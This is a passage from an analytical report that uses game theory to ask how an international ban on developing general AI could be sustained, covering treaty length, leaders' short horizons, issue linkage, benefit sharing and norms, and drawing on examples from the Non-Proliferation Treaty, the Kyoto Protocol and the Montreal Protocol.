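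The treaty did not unravel as the five-round ban did. When Russia suspended its participation, it refused inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the weapons limits. The dispute was mainly about Ukraine, not the approaching end date. But a few hundred extra warheads would not have given either side lasting control over the other, so the treaty is weak evidence about a ban that a country could gain much more by breaking.

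### A collapse that everyone can foresee

A ban without an end date could still have a last round if its members knew when it would stop working. In Gan's example, it stops working at month 18.9, when monitoring begins to cost more than either country gains from the ban. Gan does not model repeated renewals, so the paper doesn't show whether the countries would wait until then to break the ban.

In Gan's version, the punishment is the race that follows timely detection, so it does not depend on later cooperation the way grim trigger does. But Gan values compliance at 2.5 on the assumption that its benefits will last. If both countries expect a race at month 18.9, compliance only delays it.

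Suppose safety research during the delay halves the risk of catastrophe in a race, from 40% to 20%. Under Gan's formulas, the later race then gives each country a payoff of 1.6, and deterring a breakout on the first day requires a 73% chance of timely detection instead of 32%. Achieving that chance of detection would lower each country's payoff by 2.9, but replacing an immediate race with a later one would raise it by only 0.6. The ban could not begin, so the failure foreseen for month 18.9 would happen at month zero.

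Real governments would not know the date this precisely, since it depends heavily on Gan's inputs. An uncertain date works more like a random end, at least while it seems far away. The countries might also hope to postpone the end by making monitoring cheaper.

Planning an earlier restart could eliminate the dangerous period. In Gan's 36-month pause, that period runs from month 18.9 to month 31.8. A breakout begun later could not catch up before the restart. A breakout begun at month 18.9 takes 6.9 months, so if the countries planned to restart at month 25.8, no breakout begun after month 18.9 could finish first. On the same figures, the dangerous period in a five-year pause like Plan A's would last more than three years.

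A state might still start secretly in the last few months to gain a head start, so a shorter pause would also need an orderly restart. And a pause of about two years has to reduce the risk enough to be worthwhile. In Gan's simulations, an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 27% after a 12-month mutual pause and 7% after 24 months. These figures assume that the first country to finish development also ends the danger from the other's programme. If the second programme continues, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%.

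### How long should a treaty run?

Short treaties have another drawback even if everyone obeys them. Harstad studies climate agreements in which countries keep to their emission limits but decide for themselves how much to invest in green technology. A country that has invested heavily can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will demand larger cuts from it at the next negotiation. Countries that foresee this invest less, sometimes less than they would without a treaty. Short agreements can therefore leave everyone worse off than no agreement.

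In a long agreement, this problem appears mainly in the last period. Harstad finds that the limits should be tightest then, to keep countries investing. Under a ban, a state that had learned to manage with narrow AI would likewise be in a weaker bargaining position at the next renewal, because the others would know it could easily accept strict terms. Tightening limits on chips towards the end would encourage states to rely on narrow AI and slow any last-minute breakout.

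In Harstad's model, the main argument for short treaties is uncertainty about what limits will be suitable decades from now. But countries can update a treaty without letting it expire, by keeping the old rules in force until they agree on new ones. That way, no country can escape its obligations by delaying the talks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would work this way, with a review conference every three years and no expiry date.

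The option of a short treaty can still help recruit members. In one version of Harstad's model, if a country stays out, the others sign only a short agreement and invest little while they wait for it to join. This hurts the absent country too, so it has more reason to join from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9 and investment costs that rise slightly faster than the benefits of energy use fall, Harstad's formulas allow a stable coalition of 12 countries, compared with the usual limit of three in this kind of model.

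In 1995, 25 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, its terms required members to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Some states without nuclear weapons preferred fixed periods, because each renewal would give them a chance to press the nuclear powers to disarm. The conference made the treaty permanent without a vote, and also adopted a stronger review process and a set of disarmament goals. Permanent extension removed the end date, but the states that had wanted fixed periods could no longer use renewal as leverage. If the nuclear powers failed to disarm, those states could complain at the next review or leave.

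## Do leaders who expect to leave office soon make worse treaty partners?

The repeated game treats each state as a single player with one discount factor, but a state's current leader decides whether it keeps a treaty, leaves it or breaks it. A president or prime minister may be gone in a few years, even though the state can last for centuries, and a leader who will be out of office when the punishment comes has less reason to fear it.

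### A leader's discount factor

Suppose a leader values a payoff next year at 97% of the same payoff now, and has a 15% chance of losing office each year. If the leader cares only about what happens while in office, next year's payoff has a weight of 0.97 × 0.85, or about 0.82. Over three years, this effective discount factor falls to about 0.56.

Grim trigger needs a discount factor of at least 0.318 in the running example, so this leader would keep the ban even if punishment took almost six years to arrive. If T is 10, the threshold rises to 0.833, and the leader would break the ban even if the other state responded within a year. A leader sure of staying in office would keep that ban even if punishment took almost six years.

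Most leaders also care to some extent about what happens after they leave. Let w be the weight, from 0 to 1, that a leader gives to those later years compared with years in office. A payoff t years away then counts for

0.97ᵗ × [0.85ᵗ + w(1 − 0.85ᵗ)].

If w is 0.5, a payoff three years away counts for 0.74 instead of 0.56. The table shows the smallest w at which grim trigger would deter this leader.

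| Delay before punishment | T = 3.2 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 0.01 |
| 3 years | 0 | 0.41 |
| 5 years | 0 | 0.80 |
| 10 years | 0.11 | never enough |

So a leader needs to care only a little about what happens after they leave office to comply, if the prize for cheating is modest or the response is quick. If the prize is large and the response takes five years, the leader would have to care almost as much about a successor's years in office as about their own.

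### When a short horizon protects the ban

These figures assume that a violator gains at once and is punished later, but a secret programme might cost money for years before it produced anything. In the earlier example of a breakout with running costs, a player keeps the ban only if its discount factor is 0.84 or less. If a period is a year, a leader sure of staying, at 0.97, would break the ban. The insecure leader, at 0.82, would keep it, because breaking it would mean paying for a programme whose gains would probably go to someone else. If the programme cost nothing to run, the length of a leader's tenure would not affect the decision.

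Turnover is much more dangerous if general AI could keep a leader in power. Suppose a successful breakout gives the insecure leader 3.2 every year and removes the risk of losing office. If the leader cares only about years in office, success is worth about 107, compared with 14 for keeping the ban and 6 for a race. To deter this leader, the other state would need a 92% chance of detecting the programme in time, instead of 32%.

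A short horizon can also keep a leader from joining a ban. In Gan's example, each country spends 0.86 on monitoring to gain 1.5. If the leader had to pay at once and the gain came three years later, a leader with a three-year discount factor of 0.56 would value that gain at only 0.84.

### What re-election adds

Elections shorten a leader's expected time in office, but they also let voters punish a leader by denying them another term. *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2017) models two countries in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each leader can attack or keep the peace. The leaders enjoy holding office and care about their country's payoffs as much after leaving as before (w = 1).

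In the best case for peace, voters always re-elect a leader who keeps it and always dismiss one who breaks it. If Z is the value of each round in office, a leader then keeps the peace when the discount factor is at least

(T − C)/(T − R + Z).

When Z is 3, the threshold falls from 0.318 to 0.135 in the running example, and from 0.833 to 0.625 if T is 10. The higher, ordinary threshold still applies to a leader in a final term, who has no re-election to lose, and to an autocrat, whom voters cannot dismiss.

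A leader in a final term who cared nothing about what came afterwards would be an even worse partner, because that term would work like the known last round of a ban. In *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, Sahuguet and Conconi study leaders whose terms are staggered, so that one country's leader is partway through a term when the other's begins. They find that full cooperation can last only if leaders can stand again. In the published version, *Policymakers' horizon and the sustainability of international cooperation* (2009), they show that leaders with renewable terms can even find it easier to cooperate than leaders who never leave. But if voters mostly remember recent events, two leaders may collude to get re-elected even when this makes policy worse, and term limits may then help.

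The evidence comes from wars. Using data on 177 countries since 1816, Conconi and colleagues found that pairs of democracies fought less than other pairs, but only if both leaders could run for re-election. Where leaders could serve two terms, conflict was more likely in the second. They also cite Zeigler and colleagues, who found that leaders in 48 democracies were more likely to start conflicts in their final permitted term.

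These findings are better evidence about an open withdrawal from a ban than about a hidden breakout. Voters can see a war and its casualties, but they could not punish a leader for a secret AI programme while it stayed secret, and they might be pleased with it if it succeeded.

### Punishing the leader instead of the country

Voters who share in the gain from cheating need a reason to dismiss the leader responsible. In McGillivray and Smith's model, from *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, they have one because the other state refuses to cooperate with a leader who has cheated but resumes cooperation as soon as the country replaces that leader. Citizens will replace the leader if they lose no more than (C − R)δ/(1 − δ) by doing so. In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.784, that limit is 5.4.

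A leader whom citizens would remove for breaking the agreement keeps it when the discount factor is at least (T − C)/(T − C + Z). The next table compares the thresholds, again with Z = 3.

| What a violator faces | T = 3.2 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent race, no loss of office | 0.318 | 0.833 |
| Loss of office, then cooperation resumes | 0.189 | 0.714 |
| Loss of office and a permanent race | 0.135 | 0.625 |

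The threat of losing office deters a leader better than the threat of a permanent race whenever office is worth more to the leader than the difference in payoff between mutual restraint and a race, which is 1.5 here. It also avoids the problem Barrett raises, that states would rather cancel a punishment than carry it out. The punished country can end the punishment by changing its leader, which makes the threat to that leader stronger.

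Voters might still want their leader to cheat. If removing the leader reduced their payoff by less than 0.7, voters would do best if the leader broke the ban and they then dismissed the leader. Leaders who value their jobs would refuse to break the ban.

McGillivray and Smith's clearest case is Jordan. The Gulf states cut economic ties after King Hussein refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq, and the rift lasted eight years. When Hussein died in February 1999, they quickly offered money and trade, although his son had changed little in Jordan's policy. One case proves little, and McGillivray and Smith acknowledge that a direct test is difficult because leaders who would lose office for cheating seldom cheat. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that threats to punish a particular leader have little force unless citizens know the punishment will end when that leader goes.

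If a leader broke the ban, replacing that leader would not be enough to restore cooperation. The successor would inherit the trained system, the chips and the engineers, so the other states would want to see the programme dismantled first. If the breakout had already won lasting control, citizens would have no reason to remove the leader because they would face no punishment. Punishing a state until it replaces its leader seems better suited to lesser violations, such as turning inspectors away, and to sanctions, which the other states can keep up for years more safely than a race to build AI.

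### The trouble with new leaders

Replacing a leader also brings in someone whose intentions other governments do not yet know. *The Turnover Trap* (Wolford 2007) models crises between states whose successive leaders differ in resolve, and only the leaders themselves know how resolved they are. A new leader has reason to act tough, whatever their actual resolve, so that rivals will leave them alone later. A rival has reason to test the new leader. Amanda Licht, who later studied the problem with Wolford, told Binghamton University that both would prefer to avoid a war, but the chance of forcing concessions from a weak new leader tempts the rival to risk one.

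Doubt about whether a new leader would respond to a breakout could weaken deterrence under a ban, even if monitoring stayed the same. Suppose State B has a 40% chance of detecting a breakout in time, and State A will keep the ban only if the chance that B both detects a breakout and responds is at least 32%. A must then think B's leader is at least 80% likely to respond after detecting one. If A thinks a new leader is only 60% likely to respond, the combined chance is 24%, and A breaks out. The new leader might try to remove such doubts by reacting harshly to weak evidence, which would make a needless race more likely.

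Not every change of leader should have this effect. Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021), in *Same as the Old Boss?*, expect more danger when a democracy's new leader has no connection to the coalition that supported the last one. The wider evidence is mixed. Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, note that researchers have struggled to find consistent effects of reputation, partly because leaders avoid situations where a bad one would hurt them. Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, found no evidence that countries order fewer weapons from their previous suppliers after a change of leader.

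### Treaties made for the next election

A leader who might lose office can also shape the treaty itself. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, argue that governments facing elections prefer treaties that only one party would keep. Applied to a ban, suppose that keeping it costs 1 in the eyes of a cautious party, 2 in the eyes of the median voter and 3 in the eyes of a bolder party. Each would keep the ban only if the penalty for breaking it were higher than that cost:

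- With a penalty of 3.5, both parties would keep the ban, so it gives voters no reason to prefer either.
- With a penalty of 2.5, only the cautious party would keep it. The median voter wants to keep it too, which helps the cautious party.
- With a penalty of 1.5, again only the cautious party would keep it, but the median voter would rather pay the penalty, which helps the bolder party.

Either political party can therefore gain votes by negotiating a treaty too weak to bind the other if it takes office. In the talks on the Kyoto Protocol, the American delegation first aimed to hold emissions at their 1990 level. Vice President Gore, who planned to run for president in 2000, pushed it to accept a cut of 7% below that level, which the Senate was unlikely to approve. George W. Bush won the election and dropped plans to ratify the treaty. In Canada, a Liberal government promised a 6% cut. The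 Conservatives who took office in 2006 let emissions rise and later withdrew from the protocol.

Battaglini and Harstad also found, across 31 environmental treaties and 151 countries, that democracies were more likely to sign. Their evidence that democracies' treaties achieve less is mixed. In simple comparisons across 143 countries, air-pollution treaties seemed to reduce carbon dioxide more when democracies signed them, but the result reversed when the study controlled for fixed differences between countries.

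Fear of losing office can also be a reason to sign a strong treaty, because a treaty can bind the next government. *The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad, 2024) assumes that each party prefers to spend public money while in power and to leave costly policies to its successors. A treaty that takes effect later lets today's government commit its successors to those policies. *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler) finds that more countries sign when politics is unstable and polarised, especially if little of the benefit spills over to other countries.

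A ban would benefit many countries besides those that refrain from building general AI. In Harstad's formula, a treaty can have eight members when the spillover to other countries is a tenth of the benefit at home, if a party has an even chance of being in power later and values money twice as much when it controls the spending. When other countries benefit as much as the one that acts, a treaty can have three members, however unstable politics is. Harstad also warns that governments with very short horizons may sign and then cheat, because their successors will bear the consequences.

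Other governments know that a leader's successor may not honour a deal. Buisseret and Bernhardt's *Re-election and Renegotiation* gives the Paris climate agreement and the nuclear deal with Iran as examples. According to Harstad, the paper finds that the threat of election defeat can either help negotiations succeed or cause them to fail.

### Democracies and autocracies

Between 1990 and 2025, the American presidency changed hands six times and the leadership of China's Communist Party twice, an average turnover of about 17% a year in the United States and 6% in China. With the same 97% time preference and no concern for what happens after they leave office, an American president would have an average yearly discount factor of 0.81 and a Chinese leader one of 0.92. If T were 10 and punishment took a year, only the Chinese leader would meet the 0.833 threshold.

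These averages leave out important differences. A newly elected president can expect four years in office, while one near the end of a second term knows when they will leave. A change of leader also doesn't always mean a change of regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) show that research on how autocracies break down can reach different conclusions depending on whether it counts changes of leader or changes of regime. In China, the leaders changed, but the same party stayed in power and could remember a broken promise.

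Longer tenure does not make autocrats better partners in every respect. A secure autocrat could start an expensive breakout and wait for its benefits. An autocrat who feared prison or death after losing power might see general AI as protection, and would then be even harder to deter than the insecure leader in the earlier example.

American elections would also do little for a ban between these two countries. In the models of Conconi and colleagues and of McGillivray and Smith, elections make cooperation easier only if both leaders are answerable to their citizens. If only one is, the two face the ordinary threshold for cooperation, because each must trust the other.

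### What could lengthen a leader's horizon?

A political party can outlast its leader and may want a good reputation when it next holds power. The Kyoto cases suggest that the governing party affects compliance, which often changed when power passed from one party to another. A party's continuity therefore helps a ban only while a party that supports the ban governs, or if its rivals support the ban too.

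Legislatures seem better at stopping a government from joining a treaty than at keeping it in. The US Senate unanimously passed a resolution against the Kyoto terms before the negotiations ended. Its earlier approval of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty did not prevent the American withdrawal in 2019.

Permanent officials may provide more continuity. Mehrl finds that arms orders do not fall after a change of leader. This could be because ministries and armed forces maintain existing relationships, but the finding does not show that they are the cause. A leader's wish for a good legacy would raise the weight w in the earlier formula, but nobody can observe w directly, and a leader might instead hope to be remembered for building general AI first.

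Being able to make binding commitments at home may not make a government a better treaty partner either. In *Do Credible Domestic Institutions Promote Credible International Agreements?*, Conconi and Perroni find that countries can sometimes cooperate most easily when they cannot bind themselves domestically, particularly if their policies have large effects abroad. This is possibly because such governments rely on international cooperation to help them stick to their domestic policies, so they have more to lose if it collapses.

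A treaty can bring the punishment forward, though it cannot easily change how long leaders serve or what they care about. With T at 10, cutting the delay before punishment from five years to one reduces the weight that the insecure leader must give to life after office from 0.80 to 0.01. Inspectors and sanctions that work within a single term would therefore make a ban depend much less on a leader's concern for the distant future.

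## Can shared benefits and linked issues keep states in?

A treaty can also discourage a breakout by making the ban worth more to its members. States could receive money or technology as long as they comply. They could also use what political scientists call issue linkage, making other cooperation, such as trade, depend on the ban, so that a violator would lose that cooperation as well as the ban.

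### How large a benefit would be enough?

Suppose each state gets a benefit worth B in every period in which it keeps the ban, which raises C from 2.5 to 2.5 + B. In the earlier breakout model, a secret programme ends either in success or in detection. If P is the chance that detection comes first, and the violator loses the benefit in both cases, it keeps the ban when

C + B ≥ PR + (1 − P)T,

which rearranges to

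B ≥ (T − C) − P(T − R).

A state that succeeded might be powerful enough to keep collecting the benefit. It would then risk losing B only if the others caught it in time, and the benefit would have to be larger by a factor of 1/P. The table shows the benefit each state would need per period.

| Chance of timely detection | T = 3.2, winner loses benefit | T = 3.2, winner keeps it | T = 10, winner loses benefit | T = 10, winner keeps it |
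|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7 | never enough | 7.5 | never enough |
| 20% | 0.26 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 28.5 |
| 50% | none | none | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 80% | none | none | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With T at 3.2 and a 20% chance of detection, a benefit about a tenth as valuable as the ban could be enough to keep a state in. With T at 10, even a 50% chance of detection leaves a gap of 3.0, more than the 2.5 the ban is worth.

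Two identical states could not close that gap by paying each other, because each payment would lower the payer's own C. Their cooperation has to create a new benefit. Payments work better when one state is more tempted than the other to break the ban. But the payer gains only 1.5 when the ban replaces a race, and at Gan's prices it already spends 0.86 of that on monitoring.

### Borrowing deterrence from another agreement

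Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out the theory of linkage for firms that compete in several markets at once. The same reasoning applies to two states with a ban and a trade pact. For each agreement, let G be what a state gains by cheating for one round, and L what it loses in every later round once cooperation has ended. Under grim trigger, each agreement holds by itself if

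G ≤ δL/(1 − δ).

Now suppose that a violation of either agreement ends both. A state that means to cheat should then cheat on both at once, because it will lose both anyway. The two conditions merge into one:

G₁ + G₂ ≤ δ(L₁ + L₂)/(1 − δ).

When two agreements are linked, deterrence only has to be sufficient in total, so a surplus in one can cover a shortfall in the other. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, illustrates this with two markets, one with rounds twice as long as the other's. Firms can cooperate in the faster market if their discount factor is at least 0.5, but in the slower one only if it is at least 0.707. If they link the markets, 0.618 is enough for both.

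The next table uses a discount factor of 0.784 and a ban with T = 10, which fails on its own. It shows the ban linked first to a strong trade pact and then to a weak one, both invented for the example.

| | Gain from cheating | Later losses, valued today | Spare deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban alone | 7.5 | 5.44 | −2.06 |
| Strong trade pact alone | 0.5 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Ban linked to strong pact | 8.0 | 9.07 | 1.07 |
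| Weak trade pact alone | 4.0 | 3.63 | −0.37 |
| Ban linked to weak pact | 11.5 | 9.07 | −2.43 |

Linking the ban to the strong pact sustains the ban, because the strong pact has more deterrence than it needs. The weak pact has none to spare, so linking it to the ban only combines two shortfalls. Linking two identical agreements doesn't help either, since both have a surplus or both have a shortfall.

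In *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, Spagnolo (2001) applies this result to treaties. If two countries are alike and the issues do not affect each other, the best design is a single agreement covering all the issues, which pools all the available deterrence. Countries that differ can also trade cooperation on one issue for cooperation on another.

The gain from pooling can be small in practice. Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021), in *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, studied two companies that lead the Israeli markets for both packaged hummus and instant coffee. They estimated that contact across the two markets could raise prices only slightly, possibly because neither company's advantage in one market was offset by its rival's advantage in the other. Linkage would likewise help a ban most if the state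 most tempted by general AI also had the most to lose from a trade war.

Even two weak agreements can support each other if the temptations to cheat never coincide. *Interactions across multiple games* (Bendor, Bolte and colleagues, 2025) models teams that face different situations at random, at most one at a time. A player can then cheat in only one situation at a time but puts all future cooperation at risk. The largest single gain from cheating, not the sum of the gains, has to be smaller than the total loss. If the losses in the table are averages, the ban and the weak pact would both survive on this condition, because the largest gain (7.5) is less than the total loss (9.07). But a government planning a breakout could probably choose when to cheat and break the trade pact at the same time.

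Bendor and colleagues also warn that useful cooperation may depend on harmful cooperation. Police officers who rely on each other in danger may also cover up each other's misconduct. Governments that used another deal to support a ban could be unable to drop that deal, however bad it became.

All of this assumes that the violator gains once and suffers the losses later. If a breakout could win lasting control, linkage would work like the benefit in the first table. With T at 10, the threat of losing a trade pact worth 1.0 a period would lower the required chance of timely detection from 83% to 72%, or to 75% if a successful violator could keep the trade.

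### When one quarrel endangers both

Linkage makes states' mistakes more damaging. In another of Thomas's examples, each of two markets has a 1/4 chance of a slump that looks like cheating. If the firms treat the markets separately, cooperation breaks down in both with probability 1/16. If a slump in either market ends cooperation in both, the probability is 7/16. The chance that cooperation survives in both markets is 9/16 either way, so the whole increase comes from cases where only one market slumps.

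States could link the agreements in one direction only. They would respond to a breakout from the ban by also ending the trade pact, but respond to cheating on trade with trade measures alone. With the strong pact, this deters violations as well as linking in both directions does, because trade measures alone are enough to enforce that pact.

If a trade war ended the pact, nothing would cover the ban's shortfall of 2.06, and the ban would fail too. Even while the two were linked, states would break the ban if they put the chance of the pact ending for good above about 3% in each round of about five years. Few trade relationships between rivals look that safe.

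Linkage also cannot easily replace monitoring. Thomas finds that linking a fully observable market with one that firms cannot fully observe may add no deterrence. Linked firms deter cheating by saving their harshest punishment for when bad signs appear in both markets at once. A firm that cheats only in the less observable market never triggers that punishment, because no bad sign appears in the other. A state could instead suspend trade whenever it suspected a breakout, but then every false alarm would disrupt trade as well.

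Using a trade agreement's threat of retaliation to enforce a ban can also weaken the trade agreement. Limão, in *Trade Policy, Cross-Border Externalities and Lobbies*, shows that if a government values trade and environmental policy independently, linking them strengthens cooperation on the issue that was harder to enforce but weakens it on the other. This makes sense if governments have already cut tariffs as far as the threat of retaliation allows, because they would then have to accept higher tariffs to support a ban.

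### Shutting out non-members

The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members may not trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, credits the threat of losing this trade with keeping countries in. When Russia was about to miss its obligations in the 1990s, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett says the threat worked.

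Drawing on a 1997 paper on trade sanctions, Barrett explains that such a rule makes a country want to join if enough others have joined. Without the rule, each country would rather stay out and let others bear the cost.

In the earlier model of 100 states, a state saves 3 by staying out. Suppose that trade with each of the other states is worth 0.1 and that members trade only with members. A state then does better by joining only if at least 65 others belong. With 64 or fewer, it does better to stay out and trade with the other outsiders. A treaty of this kind might therefore need a clause that delays the trade rule until enough states have signed.

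Members must also be willing to apply the rule, even though refusing to trade hurts them too. Barrett argues that the Montreal threat was credible mainly because of leakage, the shift of production abroad that would occur if members cut their own production while still trading with outsiders. Restricting trade protected what the members had already achieved.

Advanced chips would fit this pattern well under a ban. Selling chips to an outsider would help it towards a breakout, so members would have their own reason to refuse. A boycott of food or cars would not protect them in the same way, and governments would be more tempted to abandon it.

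William Nordhaus's 2015 paper *Climate Clubs* proposed a broader penalty for climate policy. Club members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same low tariff on all imports from non-members. In simulations with 15 world regions and tariffs of up to 10%, only minimal cooperation was stable without a penalty, but small tariffs could hold a large coalition together. Regions were harder to recruit when the carbon price was higher. A ban on general AI might be more like the highest carbon prices because governments want the technology so badly, so a tariff of a few per cent could be too small to change their decisions.

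### Paying members

The Montreal Protocol also covers developing countries' costs of complying, through a Multilateral Fund that its members set up in 1990. Barrett thinks these payments made the trade threat fairer, since it would be hard to justify punishing a poor country for refusing a cost it could not afford. But he argues that payments alone hardly change how much cooperation a treaty can sustain. They brought in poor countries but created the problem of making sure that rich countries kept paying.

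Collecting the money first is one way to reassure the recipients. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* (Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler, 2021) proposes that each member pay into a fund when it joins. The fund invests the money and pays some of it back every year, with larger refunds for countries that cut their emissions more. A country that leaves loses its claim to all future refunds. Gersbach and colleagues estimate that a fund of less than 0.5% of world GDP could keep every region in a treaty with modest targets.

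A deposit could deter a breakout in the same way, but someone has to hold it. If a state with general AI could seize the fund, it would lose its deposit only if the others caught it in time. With T at 10 and a 50% chance of detection, the refunds would then have to be worth 6.0 a period to each state. Small refunds can also reward emission cuts because the cuts come in small steps, whereas a breakout is a single large temptation.

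### Why a laggard might prefer technology to cash

Members could share technology instead. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. A lagging state gives up the race for "transformative AI", and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader stays in the race, so the ban applies only to the lagging state.

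Every period, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, which is immediately useful and has some chance of being the last one needed for transformative AI. Research may also cause an accident that harms both states. The state that gets transformative AI first receives a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard starts research or the leader stops sharing, both go back to acting without an agreement, which means racing in the cases that matter here. The laggard saves the cost of research and avoids repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader is sure to come first, and both suffer fewer accidents.

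Each side's willingness depends on the gap, which Stafford and Trager measure in discoveries. In one of their examples, the bargain works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind:

- With a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up the race.
- With a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather not share.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching, but not so valuable that no bargain could stop it. The stakes of the race must also be high. When they reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader no longer fears a race enough to share, however large or small its lead.

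Sharing technology can sustain a deal when paying cash would not. If the leader pays the laggard to stop research, the gap between them grows with every discovery the leader makes. At some point the laggard would be too far behind to race, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresees this starts racing before the gap gets that wide, so the leader stops paying even earlier, and the deal unravels from its end like a ban with a known last round. A single large payment is no better, because the laggard could take the money and continue its research. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to honour the deal.

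In the model, cash payments keep states in the ban for some parameter values. When ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is probably still far off, sharing benefits keeps states in but cash does not.

Stafford and Trager also model secret cheating by each side. In one version, the laggard can do hidden research, which only an accident would reveal. In another, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the states agree on a transfer at fixed intervals instead of after each discovery. Some bargains fail in these versions, but others hold even though one side cannot monitor the other at all. For example, hidden research is not worthwhile for the laggard if transformative AI is likely to take a long time or accidents are very harmful.

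Under a ban on both states, the leader would still avoid a race but would no longer get the prize that makes sharing worthwhile. The laggard might accept such a ban more readily than a promise to stay second forever. But the technology that keeps the laggard's threat to race credible would also help it break out of the ban, the same difficulty that arose with narrow AI.

### The nuclear bargain

Stafford and Trager test their idea on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union at first negotiated only a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Many other states objected to a permanent division between countries with the bomb and those without it, and several were close to being able to build one. Starting in 1967, the superpowers revised the text, and Article IV of the final treaty promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses of nuclear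 energy.

This resembles the model's middle range. Some states were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers, but most were still so far from one that they wanted help with nuclear power more than a weapon. Stafford and Trager count about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons, of which only nine have done so.

Civilian help may not explain much of that record. Some states also had security guarantees from a nuclear ally. The historian Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, denies that the treaty was meant to trade civilian help for giving up the bomb. He argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that gave up the bomb and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential to winning over the states that had to give up weapons.

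Critics also worry that help with nuclear power spreads the ability to make bombs. Several studies reviewed by Stafford and Trager found that states receiving civilian assistance were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. This could be partly because states that already wanted a bomb asked for more help. One of these studies, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that members of the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

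India's nuclear test in 1974 showed that civilian nuclear help could contribute to a bomb, and most major suppliers then began to help only states that had joined non-proliferation agreements. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that this persuaded some countries to sign. A ban on AI should likewise attach conditions to help from the start. Misuse of that help would be harder to detect, however, because a state that diverts nuclear fuel has to handle radioactive material that inspectors can measure, whereas copied software leaves no such trace.

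### What proposals for AI offer

Dennis, Manning and Clare (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, define benefit sharing as efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits. In a summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three approaches, which are to share resources, access or profits. Each would have a different effect on a ban:

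- Resources such as chips and training would be valuable to members, but they could also speed up a breakout.
- Access to permitted AI systems over the internet would teach the recipient less, and the provider could end it within minutes. But a state that depended on such access would not stay close enough to race, so it could not punish a provider that cut it off.
- Profits are easy to divide, but they have the weakness of cash in Stafford and Trager's model.

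Sharing profits also suits a ban poorly because much of the money would have come from general AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, give the example of the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. If the ban worked, companies might never make profits that large.

Offering states a place in a joint laboratory has the same drawback. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several plans that would allow only an international institution to train models above a certain size. The paper itself recommends a treaty with strict oversight and the power to pause development, not an indefinite ban. A joint laboratory could attract members by promising them a share in the most advanced AI, but a ban on general AI would have to stop the laboratory before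 it built that AI.

Members could still work together on safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines the risks of this work advancing AI capabilities, revealing sensitive information or giving a rival opportunities to do harm. States could choose topics where these risks are lower. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's plan offers members supervised computing for permitted uses, and members who left would lose access to it.

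Nobody has estimated what any of these offers would be worth to a government compared with general AI. If T is 3.2, supervised computing and access to medical AI could plausibly be worth the 0.26 needed at a 20% chance of detection. If T is 10, they would have to be worth 5.7, more than twice as much as the ban.

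## Can norms and taboos hold a ban when payoffs do not?

If no feasible benefit can outweigh the temptation to break a ban, a government might still keep it because it thinks breaking it would be wrong. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) defines a norm as a shared expectation about behaviour, a standard of right or wrong. A taboo is an especially forceful norm that people follow without weighing the alternatives, and they expect something terrible to happen if anyone breaks it.

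### What a norm could change

A norm could help a ban in three ways:

- It could add a cost to breaking the ban, such as guilt, shame or other countries' outrage.
- It could lead each state to expect restraint from the others, so that they settle on keeping the ban when racing is also an equilibrium.
- It could stop governments from considering a breakout at all.

If a norm lowers the value of an unanswered breakout by n, the temptation ratio in the running example becomes (T − n − C)/(T − n − R).

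| Cost of violating the norm (n) | Temptation ratio, T = 3.2 | Temptation ratio, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.318 | 0.833 |
| 0.3 | 0.211 | 0.828 |
| 0.7 | no temptation | 0.819 |
| 3 | no temptation | 0.750 |
| 7.5 | no temptation | no temptation |

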